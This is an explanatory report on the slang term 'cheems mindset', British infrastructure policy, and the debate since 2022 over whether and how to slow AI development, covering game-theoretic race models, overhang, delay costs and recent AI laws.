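# Cheems mindset: the charge of reflexive "can't do" thinking and the debate over slowing AI

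## What "cheems mindset" means and where it comes from

Cheems mindset is British internet slang, dating from about 2021, for the habit of reflexively deciding that something cannot or should not be done. It started in policy circles, among people who thought Britain had talked itself out of building houses, railways and power stations. Since late 2022, people on both sides of the debate over slowing the development of artificial intelligence have also used it.

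In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, a December 2022 essay from AI Impacts, Katja Grace illustrates cheems mindset, which Grace also calls a "can't do attitude", with a suggested trip to the beach. The friend you invite mentions a parcel that is due later, the wind, and a jacket that needs washing. By the time you have dealt with all of that, it is getting close to dinner. Grace allows that the friend may simply not want to go, and "No thanks, I hate sand" would be a perfectly good answer. But Grace thinks people also differ in general outlook, with some looking for ways to make a thing happen and others looking for reasons why it can't.

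### The dog and the phrase

Cheems is a Shiba Inu. Know Your Meme's *Cheems* traces the picture to a September 2017 Instagram post of a dog named Balltze, and the character to a comic posted on the Reddit forum r/dogelore in June 2019. Cheems likes cheeseburgers but pronounces the word "cheemsburbger", and the extra m became a running joke. In May 2020 a new format, "Swole Doge vs. Cheems", spread across Reddit and Facebook. It compares two generations of the same group, showing the old one as an absurdly muscular dog and the new one as Cheems. In one version, the muscular dog is a 1990s phone boasting that it is indestructible, and Cheems is a 2020 phone begging not to be touched. According to The Daily Dot's *The beefy legacy of the Swole Doge meme* (2024), the muscular dog stands for strength of character and old-fashioned masculinity, and Cheems for the opposite. The contrast understandably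 appealed to people who believed their country had stopped building things.

People usually credit the phrase "cheems mindset" to Sam Bowman, a London policy writer who edits the magazine Works in Progress (not the AI researcher of the same name). Jeremy Driver, who later worked for the campaign group Britain Remade, explained what it meant on the Substack blog Normielisation. Driver's "Personal Cheems Mindset" appeared on 16 March 2022. Its subtitle, "2Cheems2Furious", is a joke about film sequels, which suggests that readers already knew the political meaning. A follow-up collecting reactions came three days later.

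Cheems mindset has two versions. In the policy version, someone treats an obstacle to a reform as a fixed fact, saying for example that the planning system won't allow it or that the Treasury would never pay. Either claim may well be true this year. The mistake is to treat something like a planning rule as permanent, and so never ask who made it or what it would take to change it.

The personal version concerns one's own life. Driver describes it as reflexively choosing inaction over action, and in particular as finding reasons not to do things that have either high expected value or "a huge upside with very little downside risk".

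"Reflexive" means that someone rejects an idea first and finds reasons afterwards. Someone who thinks an idea over for a week and then drops it doesn't have cheems mindset, even if their reasoning was bad.

The phrase "inaction over action" limits cheems mindset to a bias against acting, so it doesn't cover someone who says yes to everything without thinking. The phrase is also ambiguous, because what counts as inaction depends on how you describe the choice. Neighbours who spend their evenings fighting a housing estate are taking action, and this counts as inaction only if the action you had in mind was building the estate.

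The expected value of an action is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Suppose someone who wants to work at a small company considers emailing its founder out of the blue. In this invented example, the email takes half an hour to write and has a 2 per cent chance of leading to a job worth £10,000 more to the writer than their present one. The expected gain is 0.02 × £10,000, or £200, for half an hour's work, so the email is worth sending even though it will almost certainly fail. Someone with a can't-do attitude would be right that it probably won't work, but wrong to treat that as enough reason not to try.

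The other half of the definition, a huge upside with little downside, covers cases where nobody can sensibly estimate the odds. You may have no idea whether the founder reads emails from strangers, but the worst likely outcome is silence, and knowing that the loss is small is almost enough to decide. This half doesn't cover reluctance to risk a large or unknown loss. To call that reluctance cheems, you would have to use the expected-value half and show that the result is positive.

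If cheems mindset means passing up things with high expected value, then anyone who applies the label needs to argue that the thing in question has high expected value. People who enjoy making the accusation tend to forget this. The policy version has a similar gap, since showing that an obstacle can be moved doesn't show that anyone should move it.

### A tunnel and some reactors

The Lower Thames Crossing is a planned road tunnel between Kent and Essex. *Foundations*, an essay on Britain's economic stagnation by Bowman, Ben Southwood and Samuel Hughes, puts its planning documents at 360,000 pages and the cost of the application alone at £297 million, more than twice what Norway spent building the world's longest road tunnel. This report applies the label "cheems" to the case as an illustration, but it fits well.

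No minister can change the river or the ground, but the 360,000 pages exist because British law and regulators require them, and a different law would require fewer. The cheems response, that big tunnels in the south-east of England just are like this, reflexively lumps all of these obstacles together as "difficult". Separating them lets us ask how much of the £297 million would disappear under different rules, and what would be lost along with it.

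The Norwegian comparison doesn't settle that, because a tunnel through a mountain is a different job from one under a busy estuary, and some of those pages presumably protect somebody's home or a marsh. It does show that tunnels don't always require £297 million of paperwork.

Nuclear power is the stronger example, because Britain has built it quickly before, so the obstacle can't be physics. *Why British nuclear flopped*, a Works in Progress article, reports that by 1965 the country had built more nuclear power stations than the United States, the Soviet Union and France combined. Approval took months, and construction regularly took less than five years. Hinkley Point C, now under construction in south-west England, will have taken at least 13 years, and its power will cost six times as much per unit as power from a modern South Korean station.

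In *Podcast #260*, an episode from the magazine Quillette, Bowman told Iona Italia that nuclear plants are costly "because we have chosen for them to be expensive", and called most of Britain's problems self-inflicted and therefore fixable. Bowman was much less optimistic about wind. The wind doesn't always blow, so gas plants have to stand by, and Bowman regards these limits as more or less built in unless batteries improve enormously, which won't happen in the next six or twelve months.

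Even the person credited with the phrase thinks some obstacles are real. A supporter of wind power might still object that rewriting nuclear regulation and then building the reactors will also take more than twelve months, and that if nuclear can count on reforms that haven't happened yet, wind should be able to count on batteries that don't exist yet. There may be a good reply, though someone still has to argue it, which is that Parliament can change a regulation simply by deciding to, while nobody can create a battery that way.

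The British government has come to accept part of this diagnosis. A government taskforce on nuclear regulation produced the Fingleton Report, which, according to the law firm Reed Smith's summary, *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, blamed a culture of complacency, extreme aversion to risk and a "status quo mindset that perpetuates inefficiency". Keir Starmer accepted the taskforce's recommendations in December 2025, which a writer in The Spectator Australia called promising. Acceptance doesn't guarantee that anything will be built, but it shows that a prime minister can agree to rewrite rules that people had treated as fixed.

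The failures listed in the report also suggest that optimism alone would not get reactors built on time. Several regulators share the work and none of them leads. The legislation rewards following the process over getting a result, and the companies have little reason to push because they are close to monopolies.

### Telling a reflex from a judgement

A feasibility judgement is a considered estimate of whether an action could succeed and what it would take. The answer can be "no", which sounds the same to an observer as the reflexive "no" of cheems mindset.

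An argument about British housing shows that pessimism can be reasoned rather than reflexive. Many reformers want to override the NIMBYs ("not in my back yard"), residents who object to building near their homes. In *Don't crush the NIMBYs*, Springbett argues that the typical voter is a NIMBY, as is even a voter friendlier to building than 95 per cent of the electorate, so any planning system will have to cope with local objections. Springbett identifies the obstacle and roughly how big it is, and a good survey could prove the claim wrong. Driver, on the reforming side, takes a similar approach by writing up polling on what Scots think of the ban on new nuclear power in Scotland.

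Saying that a reform is politically impossible helps make it so, because people who hear it keep quiet, and their silence then looks like proof. This is a reason to ask first whether a policy would be any good, and then whether it could pass.

Cheems mindset overlaps with several ideas in psychology. Status quo bias is a preference for the current situation simply because it is the current one. Someone can have it while fully believing that change is possible. Learned helplessness develops when a person fails repeatedly whatever they do, concludes that effort is useless, and goes on not trying after circumstances have changed. One reader, commenting on a forum copy of *Let's think about slowing down AI*, considered learned helplessness a narrower case of cheems mindset. That seems about right, since plenty of people with cheems mindset have never tried the thing in question, let alone failed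 at it.

Defensive decision-making means picking the option that will be easiest to defend if something goes wrong. For example, an official might ask for one more bat survey before approving a road because nobody loses their job for requesting one. The official may have calculated this deliberately, and may privately think the road should go ahead. This looks like cheems mindset from the outside, but it needs a different remedy, because telling the official to think bigger will achieve nothing while whoever signs still takes the blame.

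In practice, three questions help.

One sign of cheems mindset is that new objections appear as the old ones are solved, as in the beach example. This isn't conclusive, since a hard project has many obstacles and an honest critic may only notice the fourth after you have dealt with the third. Someone with a real objection can usually tell you what would remove it, so a fairer test is to ask in advance, "If we sorted out the parcel and the jacket, would you come?"

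One test of an objection is whether the objector holds rival plans to the same standard. "It might not work" counts against almost any plan, including the one the objector prefers. If someone calls a 20 per cent chance of success hopeless for one plan and a decent gamble for another with similar stakes, something other than the odds is driving the decision. Doing nothing is a rival plan too, because it also has downsides and might go badly.

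One sign of cheems mindset is that someone sounds certain but hasn't made even a rough estimate. Others can argue with "This would take about ten years and I'd give it one chance in five", but not with "that'll never happen". Having an estimate proves little by itself, since people sometimes invent numbers to justify conclusions they had already reached. Having none at all is more telling.

These questions work just as well on the people making the accusation, and should be asked of them too, because the label is an insult. It compares an opponent to a feeble dog that can't say "cheeseburger". Worse, it shifts the argument from whether a tunnel, say, is worth its price to what is wrong with the person who doubts it. That person may well have decided by reflex and still be right that the tunnel is a waste of money.

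I think most fair-minded users of the term would admit that this objection is mostly right and that it limits what the charge can establish. If the charge is justified, it shows that a particular "no" carries little weight and that someone should examine the question properly, but it doesn't show that the answer is yes. The label is probably most useful when people apply it to themselves, as in the personal version, because there is no opponent to insult and they can check their own suspect reasons.

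The opposite error is action bias, the tendency to act when doing nothing would be better. A doctor might prescribe antibiotics for a cold, which they can't cure, because the patient expects to leave with something. A government might pass a law after a scandal mainly to have passed one. Someone who takes the campaign against cheems mindset too far will be prone to action bias, because they have learned to hear every "let's not" as cowardice. People who reflexively say yes or no both fail to weigh whether the action is worth taking, and which habit does more damage depends on how much harm the action would do if it went wrong.

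In the dispute over AI, those harms could be very large. The dispute centres on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, and on alignment, the technical work of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Some people fear that companies will build systems more capable than humans before that work succeeds, and that these systems could cause human extinction by pursuing goals nobody intended.

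## Katja Grace's argument that slowing AI was dismissed too quickly

People who fear that companies will build an AI that kills everyone could try to stop them, or at least slow them down. Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, noticed that the people most afraid of AI had mostly ruled this out. In her December 2022 AI Impacts essay, she went through their reasons and found most of them weak.

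Grace "could go either way" on whether anyone should try to slow AI in the near term, though her tentative guess is yes. She argues more firmly that people should think about it properly before dismissing the idea.

Grace counts three things as slowing AI. Progress could slow overall, for instance because funding fell. Researchers could move from work that leads towards dangerous systems to other work. Or they could halt a category of work until they had strong confidence in its safety, which for some systems might mean never starting again. This broad definition makes it hard to argue that slowing AI is impossible, because one funder might move some money even if a worldwide ban is difficult. But it also makes Grace's case easier to argue, since showing that a funder could move some money doesn't show that governments could enforce a pause.

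### The double standard

The essay opens with a short, rather unkind dialogue. Some people say that AI might kill everyone, so they should design a godlike AI of perfect goodness to prevent it. Others say this sounds ambitious. The first group replies that it's very important and that they are extremely smart. A decade and a half later, they give up. Someone then suggests stopping people from building the dangerous AI, and the first group answers that this would mean coordinating lots of people, and they aren't delusional.

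The argument behind the joke goes roughly like this:

1. People who feared AI met the difficulty of alignment with enormous effort, but took the difficulty of coordination as a reason to stop.
2. It isn't obvious that coordination is the harder task.
3. So they held the two to different standards of ambition, without a good reason.

Grace thinks people approached alignment like a friend who gets you to the beach despite having no towels or transport, but when someone mentioned slowing down AI, they acted like a friend who worries about parcels and jackets. Grace writes that if people had taken the same can't-do attitude towards alignment, there would be no AI safety community, because Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on the problem, would have noticed the obstacles in 2005 and given up.

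One reader of the essay objected to its use of "we". A handful of researchers can work on alignment without anyone's permission, but to slow AI they need the agreement of companies and governments, which have strong reasons to refuse. Someone could therefore spend years on alignment and none on slowing AI without applying a double standard, because they have the skills for alignment but no influence over companies or governments.

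This is a good objection, but it proves less than it seems to. Researchers who solved alignment would still have to persuade whoever builds the first dangerous system to use their solution. Grace also points out that many people outside the AI safety community have a stake in the matter. People with no good options themselves may be able to talk to someone who has them.

Grace argues that coordinating to slow AI might be easier than aligning a superhuman machine, partly because breaking things takes less understanding than making them. Regulators who know little about an industry often slow it down by accident, but nobody would align a superhuman machine that way. She also guesses that convincing the ten most relevant leaders of AI companies would produce a decent slowdown, though she admits she has little evidence for this.

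Grace also argues that a slowdown needn't last forever. One extra year gives the world eight billion more person-years, and people would need to use only a tiny part of that well. Public opinion can also change quickly, as it did about covid in February 2020. Grace suspects that people thinking about AI risk treat any force above zero as infinitely strong, so they count a temporary pause as no pause. She calls this diagnosis "very possibly" unfair.

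All of this makes it look feasible to slow AI somehow. It does less to show that a clumsy rule would make anyone safer.

### Technologies that people have held back

Grace lists counterexamples to the idea that someone will inevitably build any technology that is worth money. The US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year. Many countries have held back nuclear power. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of humans, even though they might make a country more competitive and countries never explicitly agreed to abstain. China imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of embryos that became babies.

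Even technologies that nobody opposes can take a long time to be developed. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although around 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial illnesses at the time. If economic forces were as overpowering as people say, someone should have tried sooner.

The case closest to what Grace has in mind comes from biology. In the 1970s some scientists were putting cancer-causing genes into E. coli, a bacterium that lives in the human gut and spreads between people. In Hear This Idea's podcast episode *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, Grace says somebody eventually realised that this could be a global disaster. Scientists called for a moratorium and got one, although many of their colleagues opposed it. Participants at a conference at Asilomar in California then sorted experiments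 by risk, set precautions for each class and prohibited the most dangerous. Grace adds that it's unclear how dangerous the work was.

Grace argues that a lot of coordination doesn't require the kind of treaty she thinks people picture, which every country signs and wants to break. The whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because almost nobody wants to eat it. Many people think Victorian clothes look nicer than modern ones but never wear them, because it would be weird. A norm about acceptable speech can spread from a small core of believers if people also fear punishment for failing to punish others. And if building advanced AI would be bad even for the builder, then it resembles eating sand, and spreading accurate information might be most of what is needed to prevent it.

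The sand comparison is flawed because companies could build a doomsday machine without ever deciding to, through small and usually beneficial improvements, whereas eating sand has no benefits along the way. As another reader of the essay put it, a company decides whether to build an AI 1 per cent better than the current best, and this usually goes well, producing prettier pictures or better predictions about proteins. One of these steps may kill everyone, but nobody knows which, and if 99 companies stop in time, the hundredth can still take it.

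AI Impacts went on to study some of the restrained technologies in detail. In *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, published in April 2023, Rick Korzekwa drew lessons from three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger. Geoengineering, meaning deliberate intervention to cool the planet, might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented even the research. Safety oversight has made nuclear plants in the United States ten times as expensive to build. Trials that deliberately infected volunteers might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until after regulators had approved several vaccines.

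Korzekwa's biggest doubt about these cases is who would have made the money. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air for everybody, which a power company can't charge for, whereas an AI company can charge for its product. It can also charge sooner. A commenter on the forum post *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argued that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later, and that this would make it harder to build support for regulation than it was with nuclear power.

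AI differs from geoengineering and nuclear power in other ways. Geoengineering's critics made the subject taboo while few people worked on it, whereas thousands of researchers have already built careers in AI. Inspectors can recognise a half-built reactor, but may struggle to tell a data centre training an AI from one updating a search engine. I think the most worrying difference is how much failure the world can tolerate. A country that builds half as many nuclear plants roughly halves its risk. But if a single AI system could endanger everyone, Korzekwa notes, slowing AI as successfully as nuclear power was slowed would still be inadequate. Nuclear power may also be an uncomfortable precedent because governments that held back power stations kept building nuclear weapons.

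So the list refutes the claim that people never hold back a valuable technology, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that they could hold back AI. Much of the list is also provisional. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a later version, has only Heninger's three cases under "investigated" and lists human genetic engineering as merely plausible.

### Scott Alexander and the race games

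In August 2022 Scott Alexander published *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In the podcast version (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), he opens by imagining a "fossil fuel community" in which Exxon and Greenpeace go to the same parties and Greta Thunberg might get bored and become a coal baron. He says AI was a bit like this, since two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, which were also the two biggest companies making AI more capable.

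Alexander then gave reasons why safety people might not want to fight the companies. One was the fear that slowing AI down would mostly slow the United States and the more careful companies, and somebody reckless would win the arms race.

Grace replied that the situation may not be an arms race, and used simple games to show why. In an ordinary arms race, two players each choose whether to build weapons. Building costs 1 unit. A player who builds when the other doesn't takes all of the other's possessions, worth 10 units. Each player does better by building, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if neither built. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

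Now suppose that the thing you build might destroy everything, in which case each player would lose 10 units. The table gives your payoff in three versions of the game.

| Chance that building destroys everything | Neither builds | Only you build | Only the other player builds | Both build |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% (arms race) | 0 | +9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% ("suicide race") | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

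At 50 per cent, a lone builder has an even chance of gaining 9 or losing 11, which averages −1 and is worse than the 0 a player gets if nobody builds. But if the other player is going to build anyway, a player loses 10 by holding back and only 6 by joining in. Each player therefore does best by copying the other.

Grace works out only these versions, but the same payoffs give the risk levels at which the better choice changes. If the risk is *p*, a lone builder averages 9 − 20*p*, which is positive only if *p* is below 45 per cent. Joining a player who is already building averages −1 − 10*p*, which beats −10 only if *p* is below 90 per cent. Building is therefore always the better choice below a 45 per cent risk. Between 45 and 90 per cent it is better only if the other player builds, and above 90 per cent it is never better.

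Grace's own estimates of the risk are awkward for her. In a 2022 interview, *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, she put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 7 per cent, and by the time of the Hear This Idea episode in 2023 a rough calculation had given 19 per cent. Both figures are well inside the range where the game is an ordinary arms race and you should build.

Grace warns that the parameters are invented, and the results depend heavily on how bad extinction is assumed to be. In the game, human extinction is no worse than losing your possessions to a rival. If extinction is a loss of 100 units instead of 10, the 45 per cent threshold drops to about 8 per cent, and a 19 per cent risk is enough to make building alone a bad idea.

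The 90 per cent threshold stays the same however bad you assume extinction to be. If the other player is certain to build, you face the same risk of extinction whether or not you build too, so how bad extinction would be doesn't affect your decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the same result with a more elaborate model, in which the size of a catastrophe that everyone shares doesn't deter anyone.

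The result holds only if your joining the race adds nothing to the danger, which seems doubtful. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) assumes instead that racing makes disaster more likely, because developers sacrifice safety for speed. Suppose the risk of extinction is 10 per cent if your rival builds alone and 20 per cent if you both race, and extinction is worth −100. Joining then has an expected value of −21 and holding back has one of −19, so you should hold back even from a race that you are sure to lose.

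In the middle range, the better choice depends on what you expect the other player to do. With Grace's payoffs and a 50 per cent risk, building becomes the better bet once you think there is more than a 20 per cent chance that your rival will build. With extinction at 100 units, the threshold rises to 92 per cent. Two players who both regard extinction as far worse than defeat can therefore trust each other quite a lot, provided that each knows what the other thinks.

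This is why Grace emphasizes communication. On Hear This Idea, Grace suggested that the United States slow down a lot on its own, a proposal even Grace called wild. China would then see a rival giving up an advantage, which is better evidence of real fear than a diplomat's speech. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

Grace also built a richer model in a spreadsheet, in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, unaligned AI has only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom, plus a further 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future. Your rival has put everything into speed and is slightly more likely than you to spoil a good outcome. If you put everything into safety, your chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to zero.

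In the model, you should put everything into safety, even though the example sounds like a case for racing. Half of your safety work also benefits your rival, and getting the rival halfway to a safe system is worth more than an even chance of building an unsafe one yourself. This result depends heavily on how much of your work reaches the rival, because if none did, you would have given up the race for nothing. Grace says the models "probably aren't very good", and claims only that the right speed is much less obvious than people assume.

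Grace also questions who is supposed to be racing. If the United States would gladly slow down if not for China, she argues, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. People who say "we can't" slow AI usually mean their own country or circle of friends, and someone else may be able to slow it.

Alexander's second worry was that coordinating anything with the whole world is very hard, and that some countries are "large, scary, and hard to talk to". Besides the examples of sand and Victorian dress, Grace cites the experience of recently writing to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia. Perhaps a hundred wrote back, much as Americans do. This shows that researchers there answer emails, but it is not enough to show that their governments would accept a pause.

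The remaining worry was that campaigning to slow AI might look like a betrayal, or "defecting", because many people in AI safety have friends who build AI. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, expected such campaigning to make AI researchers see the safety people as enemies.

Grace thinks that calling it "defection" to push for slower AI gets the morality backwards. AI researchers presumably don't want to destroy the world, and the median respondent to Grace's survey of machine learning researchers put the chance of human extinction from AI at 5 to 10 per cent. Only about 15 per cent of those contacted replied, so worried researchers may be overrepresented. Researchers have no right to endanger everyone else, so their friends wouldn't wrong them by asking them to slow down. The companies might well retaliate, and Grace accepts that this is worth worrying about. But Grace thinks people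 with that worry should say "we might get punished", which is a prediction, instead of "we shouldn't defect", which makes caution sound dishonourable.

### Did people really dismiss it by reflex?

The claim that people had a can't-do attitude rests on conversations Grace had had. Grace acknowledges this limit, describing a "one-person window" into a large community and allowing that things might look different in Washington or in other conversations in Berkeley. Some readers found the picture unfamiliar. One pointed out that the whole field of AI governance assumes that outsiders can recognise the danger and are worth coordinating with.

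Grace's lists suggest several causes besides reflex. Some people hoped to live to see the wonders of advanced AI, and a delay might mean they died first. Others disliked conflict or associated slowing AI with terrorism. One reader added that in certain jobs, even associating with people who want to suppress AI research could lose you a promotion. Someone who keeps quiet for that reason is making a calculation, perhaps a cowardly one, which is closer to defensive decision-making than to cheems mindset.

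Grace also reports that people tended to move towards Grace's view after arguing about it. This is hard to reconcile with the beach story, in which answering objections achieved nothing. It suggests that many of the people Grace describes had never examined the question, and changed their minds fairly readily once they did.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 268*, from March 2023, Alexander asked people to stop citing the 2022 post as an argument against slowing AI, and wrote "I'm not against it". Alexander had meant the post to restart a stalled discussion. Alexander recalled that every few weeks someone had published an essay asking why nobody was trying to slow AI, without offering specifics, and "everyone agreed with them, and nothing got done".

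Alexander's complaint is different from Grace's. She met people who rejected slowing AI too quickly, whereas he met people who agreed with it and then did nothing. Both could be right about the people they knew, but telling someone who already agrees with you to drop their can't-do attitude won't help much, because they need a specific proposal. The double standard would be a mistake in either case, because it means giving one problem less effort than another without a good reason, whatever people were thinking.

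## Considered objections to slowing AI, and what has happened since 2022

In 2023 Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a debate about pausing AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but according to Scott Alexander's summary, *Pause For Thought*, they couldn't agree on what a pause would be, whether it was possible, or whether it would make things better or worse. People who fear AI and still argue publicly against a pause probably aren't doing it by reflex, so their reasons need an answer.

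### Overhang

An overhang is unused potential, such as spare computing power, that could make AI progress jump when a slowdown ends. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, raised the problem in a comment on Grace's essay.

Suppose that governments ban the training of larger models for three years, while the world's stock of AI chips keeps doubling every year. (These numbers are invented.) When the ban ends, companies can jump straight to training a model with eight times the computing power they had before. Without the ban, they would have reached that level in three doublings, and researchers could have studied what went wrong after each one.

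The powerful model doesn't arrive any sooner than it would have without a slowdown, because the companies are only catching up, but the world loses practice on the models in between. Overhang should therefore worry you a lot if you think alignment researchers learn mainly by experimenting on the latest models, and much less if you think they mainly need time.

One reply is to limit chips as well, since stopping chip production during a pause would make the jump in AI progress afterward smaller. But that is a much bigger demand, and researchers would still develop better algorithms in the meantime.

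The argument came up again in July 2026, when the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly control the pace of AI. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares the plan to stopping a fire outside the city gates and then building huge structures of dry tinder to study it. If the fire gets loose, the city burns faster than it otherwise would have. Forethought admits the analogy is flawed.

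Another response, *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, points out that a failed pause can also use up political will and whatever lead the more careful developers had. It still considers a naive slowdown probably better than nothing, but expects far more from a well-managed one. That seems sensible. Overhang is a good reason to choose a pause's timing and scope carefully, but it does little to justify ruling one out. People who raise this objection can also say what would change their minds, which distinguishes them from most people with a can't-do attitude.

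### The political cost

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, read a draft of Grace's essay and was very hesitant about its strategy. In a later review, Habryka called most of the arguments good and guessed that the essay had been very influential, since slowing AI became a much more common goal around when it came out. But Habryka also thought the earlier hesitation deserved some credit, given how people had gone about trying to slow AI.

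Campaigners had won support by talking about lost jobs, copyright, disinformation and the decline of traditional romance. Habryka thinks technological progress has been the main cause of humanity's success, so anyone who wants to stop a technology needs an argument specific to that technology. An argument based on lost jobs would have stopped a large share of the inventions that made people rich. Habryka was tempted to ally with people who make such arguments, and thought doing so was probably a good idea, but found it hard to be in an alliance without absorbing the allies' beliefs.

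This is an objection to a way of campaigning. The argument that AI might kill everyone doesn't apply to ordinary technologies like the washing machine, and people can ask for a slowdown on that ground alone. They would have fewer allies, but that may not matter much, because allies with other goals tend to get policies that serve those goals. For example, a law that makes AI companies pay for the novels they train on would please novelists and might incidentally slow the companies a little, but it wouldn't make a dangerous system safer.

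The review, like Grace's account of can't-do attitudes, is one person's impression of the people around them. Nobody has measured how much worse public reasoning about AI has become, or how much of that is the fault of people who want to slow AI.

### The cost of delay

If advanced AI would cure diseases, then people will die during a pause whom it could have saved. *Guys I might be an e/acc*, a LessWrong post, tries to count them. ("E/acc" is short for effective accelerationism, the view that people should develop AI and other technology as fast as possible.)

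About 60 million people die each year. The post assumes that AGI will arrive in 40 years, or in 50 if there is a ten-year pause, and that if it goes well it will end death immediately. A ten-year pause would therefore result in 10 × 60 million, or 600 million, more deaths. Extinction would kill everyone alive, about eight billion people. To break even, the pause has to reduce the chance of extinction by 600 million ÷ 8 billion, or 7.5 percentage points.

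The post's guess is that a pause would cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5 per cent. That would save 5 per cent of eight billion people, or 400 million lives, but the pause would also lose 600 million, for a net loss of 200 million. The post's totals for all expected deaths differ by the same amount, with 3.4 billion if there is a pause and 3.2 billion if there isn't.

To pass the test, each year of delay has to reduce the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. If the initial risk is below 7.5 per cent, a ten-year pause fails even if it removes the risk completely. Grace's 2022 estimate of about 7 per cent is just below that threshold. At her later estimate of 19 per cent, a ten-year pause would pass if it reduced the risk to 11.5 per cent.

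The result depends on what AGI does for the people who survive it. One commenter asked what would happen if it only halved the death rate. A ten-year delay would then result in 300 million more deaths, and the pause in the post would save more lives than it lost. Another asked about people not yet born, and supposed that a trillion of them might live after AGI.

| Assumption | Lives lost to a ten-year pause | Lives lost to extinction | Cut in risk needed to break even |
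|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AGI ends death; only living people count | 600 million | 8 billion | 7.5 points |
| AGI halves the death rate; only living people count | 300 million | 8 billion | 3.75 points |
| AGI ends death; a trillion future people count too | 600 million | about 1 trillion | 0.06 points |

If future people count morally, almost any pause that makes extinction less likely looks worthwhile. The post's author cares very little about whether future people get to exist, and many people would agree. Philosophers haven't settled how much this matters, and a better estimate of the death rate won't settle it either.

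The prospect of a trillion future people can also be an argument against pausing. If they can exist only once AGI has arrived safely, a permanent pause would prevent as many lives as extinction would. A pause that cut the risk of extinction by five percentage points would then do more harm than good if it had much more than a 5 per cent chance of becoming permanent. Matthew Barnett takes that danger seriously in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, arguing that ideas which now sound absurd may become mainstream as AI improves. Grace found the fear that research would never restart too wild to argue with, but the case for a pause depends on how likely that is.

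Counting deaths also gives an odd result if extinction is certain and a pause merely postpones it by ten years. Eight billion people would each get ten more years of life, but the method would count 600 million extra deaths and no benefit. The author readily accepted this when a commenter pointed it out, though most people would probably take the ten years.

The author ended up "extremely weakly against" a pause, having noticed that small changes to the guesses reverse the answer. The calculation may have flaws, but it doesn't reflect a can't-do attitude. The author had agreed with a book calling for a halt to AI, tried to work out whether the numbers supported one, and published them so that other people could put in their own.

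### How the predictions have turned out

Some people argue that AI can't be slowed, a claim that is easier to check now that several years have passed. Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, predicted that trying to slow AGI research through regulation would fail and make enemies of AI researchers. Grace took this as an example of the view that governments never regulate things that create jobs and cure diseases.

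In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, according to *The AI Pause Debate*. No leading company agreed to pause. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced a new AI company that July.

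The letter did divide AI researchers, but not in the way Byrnes expected. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, both signed it. Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, who are equally eminent, publicly argued against it. Some researchers were annoyed, but others turned out to share the worry about AI.

Byrnes was talking about laws, not letters. "Slowing AI is infeasible" could mean that laws on AI won't pass, that they won't slow it, or that governments won't agree to a pause. People often shift between these claims, and the record on each is very different.

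California's AI safety law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market, and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

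Public opinion isn't the obstacle that people feared, either. An October 2026 report on a survey of Americans by the polling centre AP-NORC is titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. They might not vote on the issue, or accept more expensive or worse products in exchange for slower development. But anyone who predicted that voters would never turn against a technology that might cure diseases was too pessimistic about the prospects for regulation. Barnett noticed that people who worry about AI also changed, from almost never demanding strict and immediate regulation before 2022 to doing so routinely afterwards.

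There is much less evidence that any of these laws slow AI. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes on half its attempts. It now doubles about every 3.6 months, or tenfold each year. At that rate, it grows slightly more than threefold in six months, the length of the pause that the letter asked for.

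Progress might have been even faster without the laws, and there is no way to test this. But the laws probably didn't slow it much, because they mostly require companies to write documents and report accidents. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, and the act applies only to companies with revenue of more than $500 million, so the fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. The European power to keep a model off the market is a stronger restriction, but it applies to selling the model, and a company could go on training the next one.

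Byrnes therefore looks right so far that regulation wouldn't slow AGI research, but perhaps for the wrong reason. Legislators have passed laws that do other things, rather than trying to slow AI and failing.

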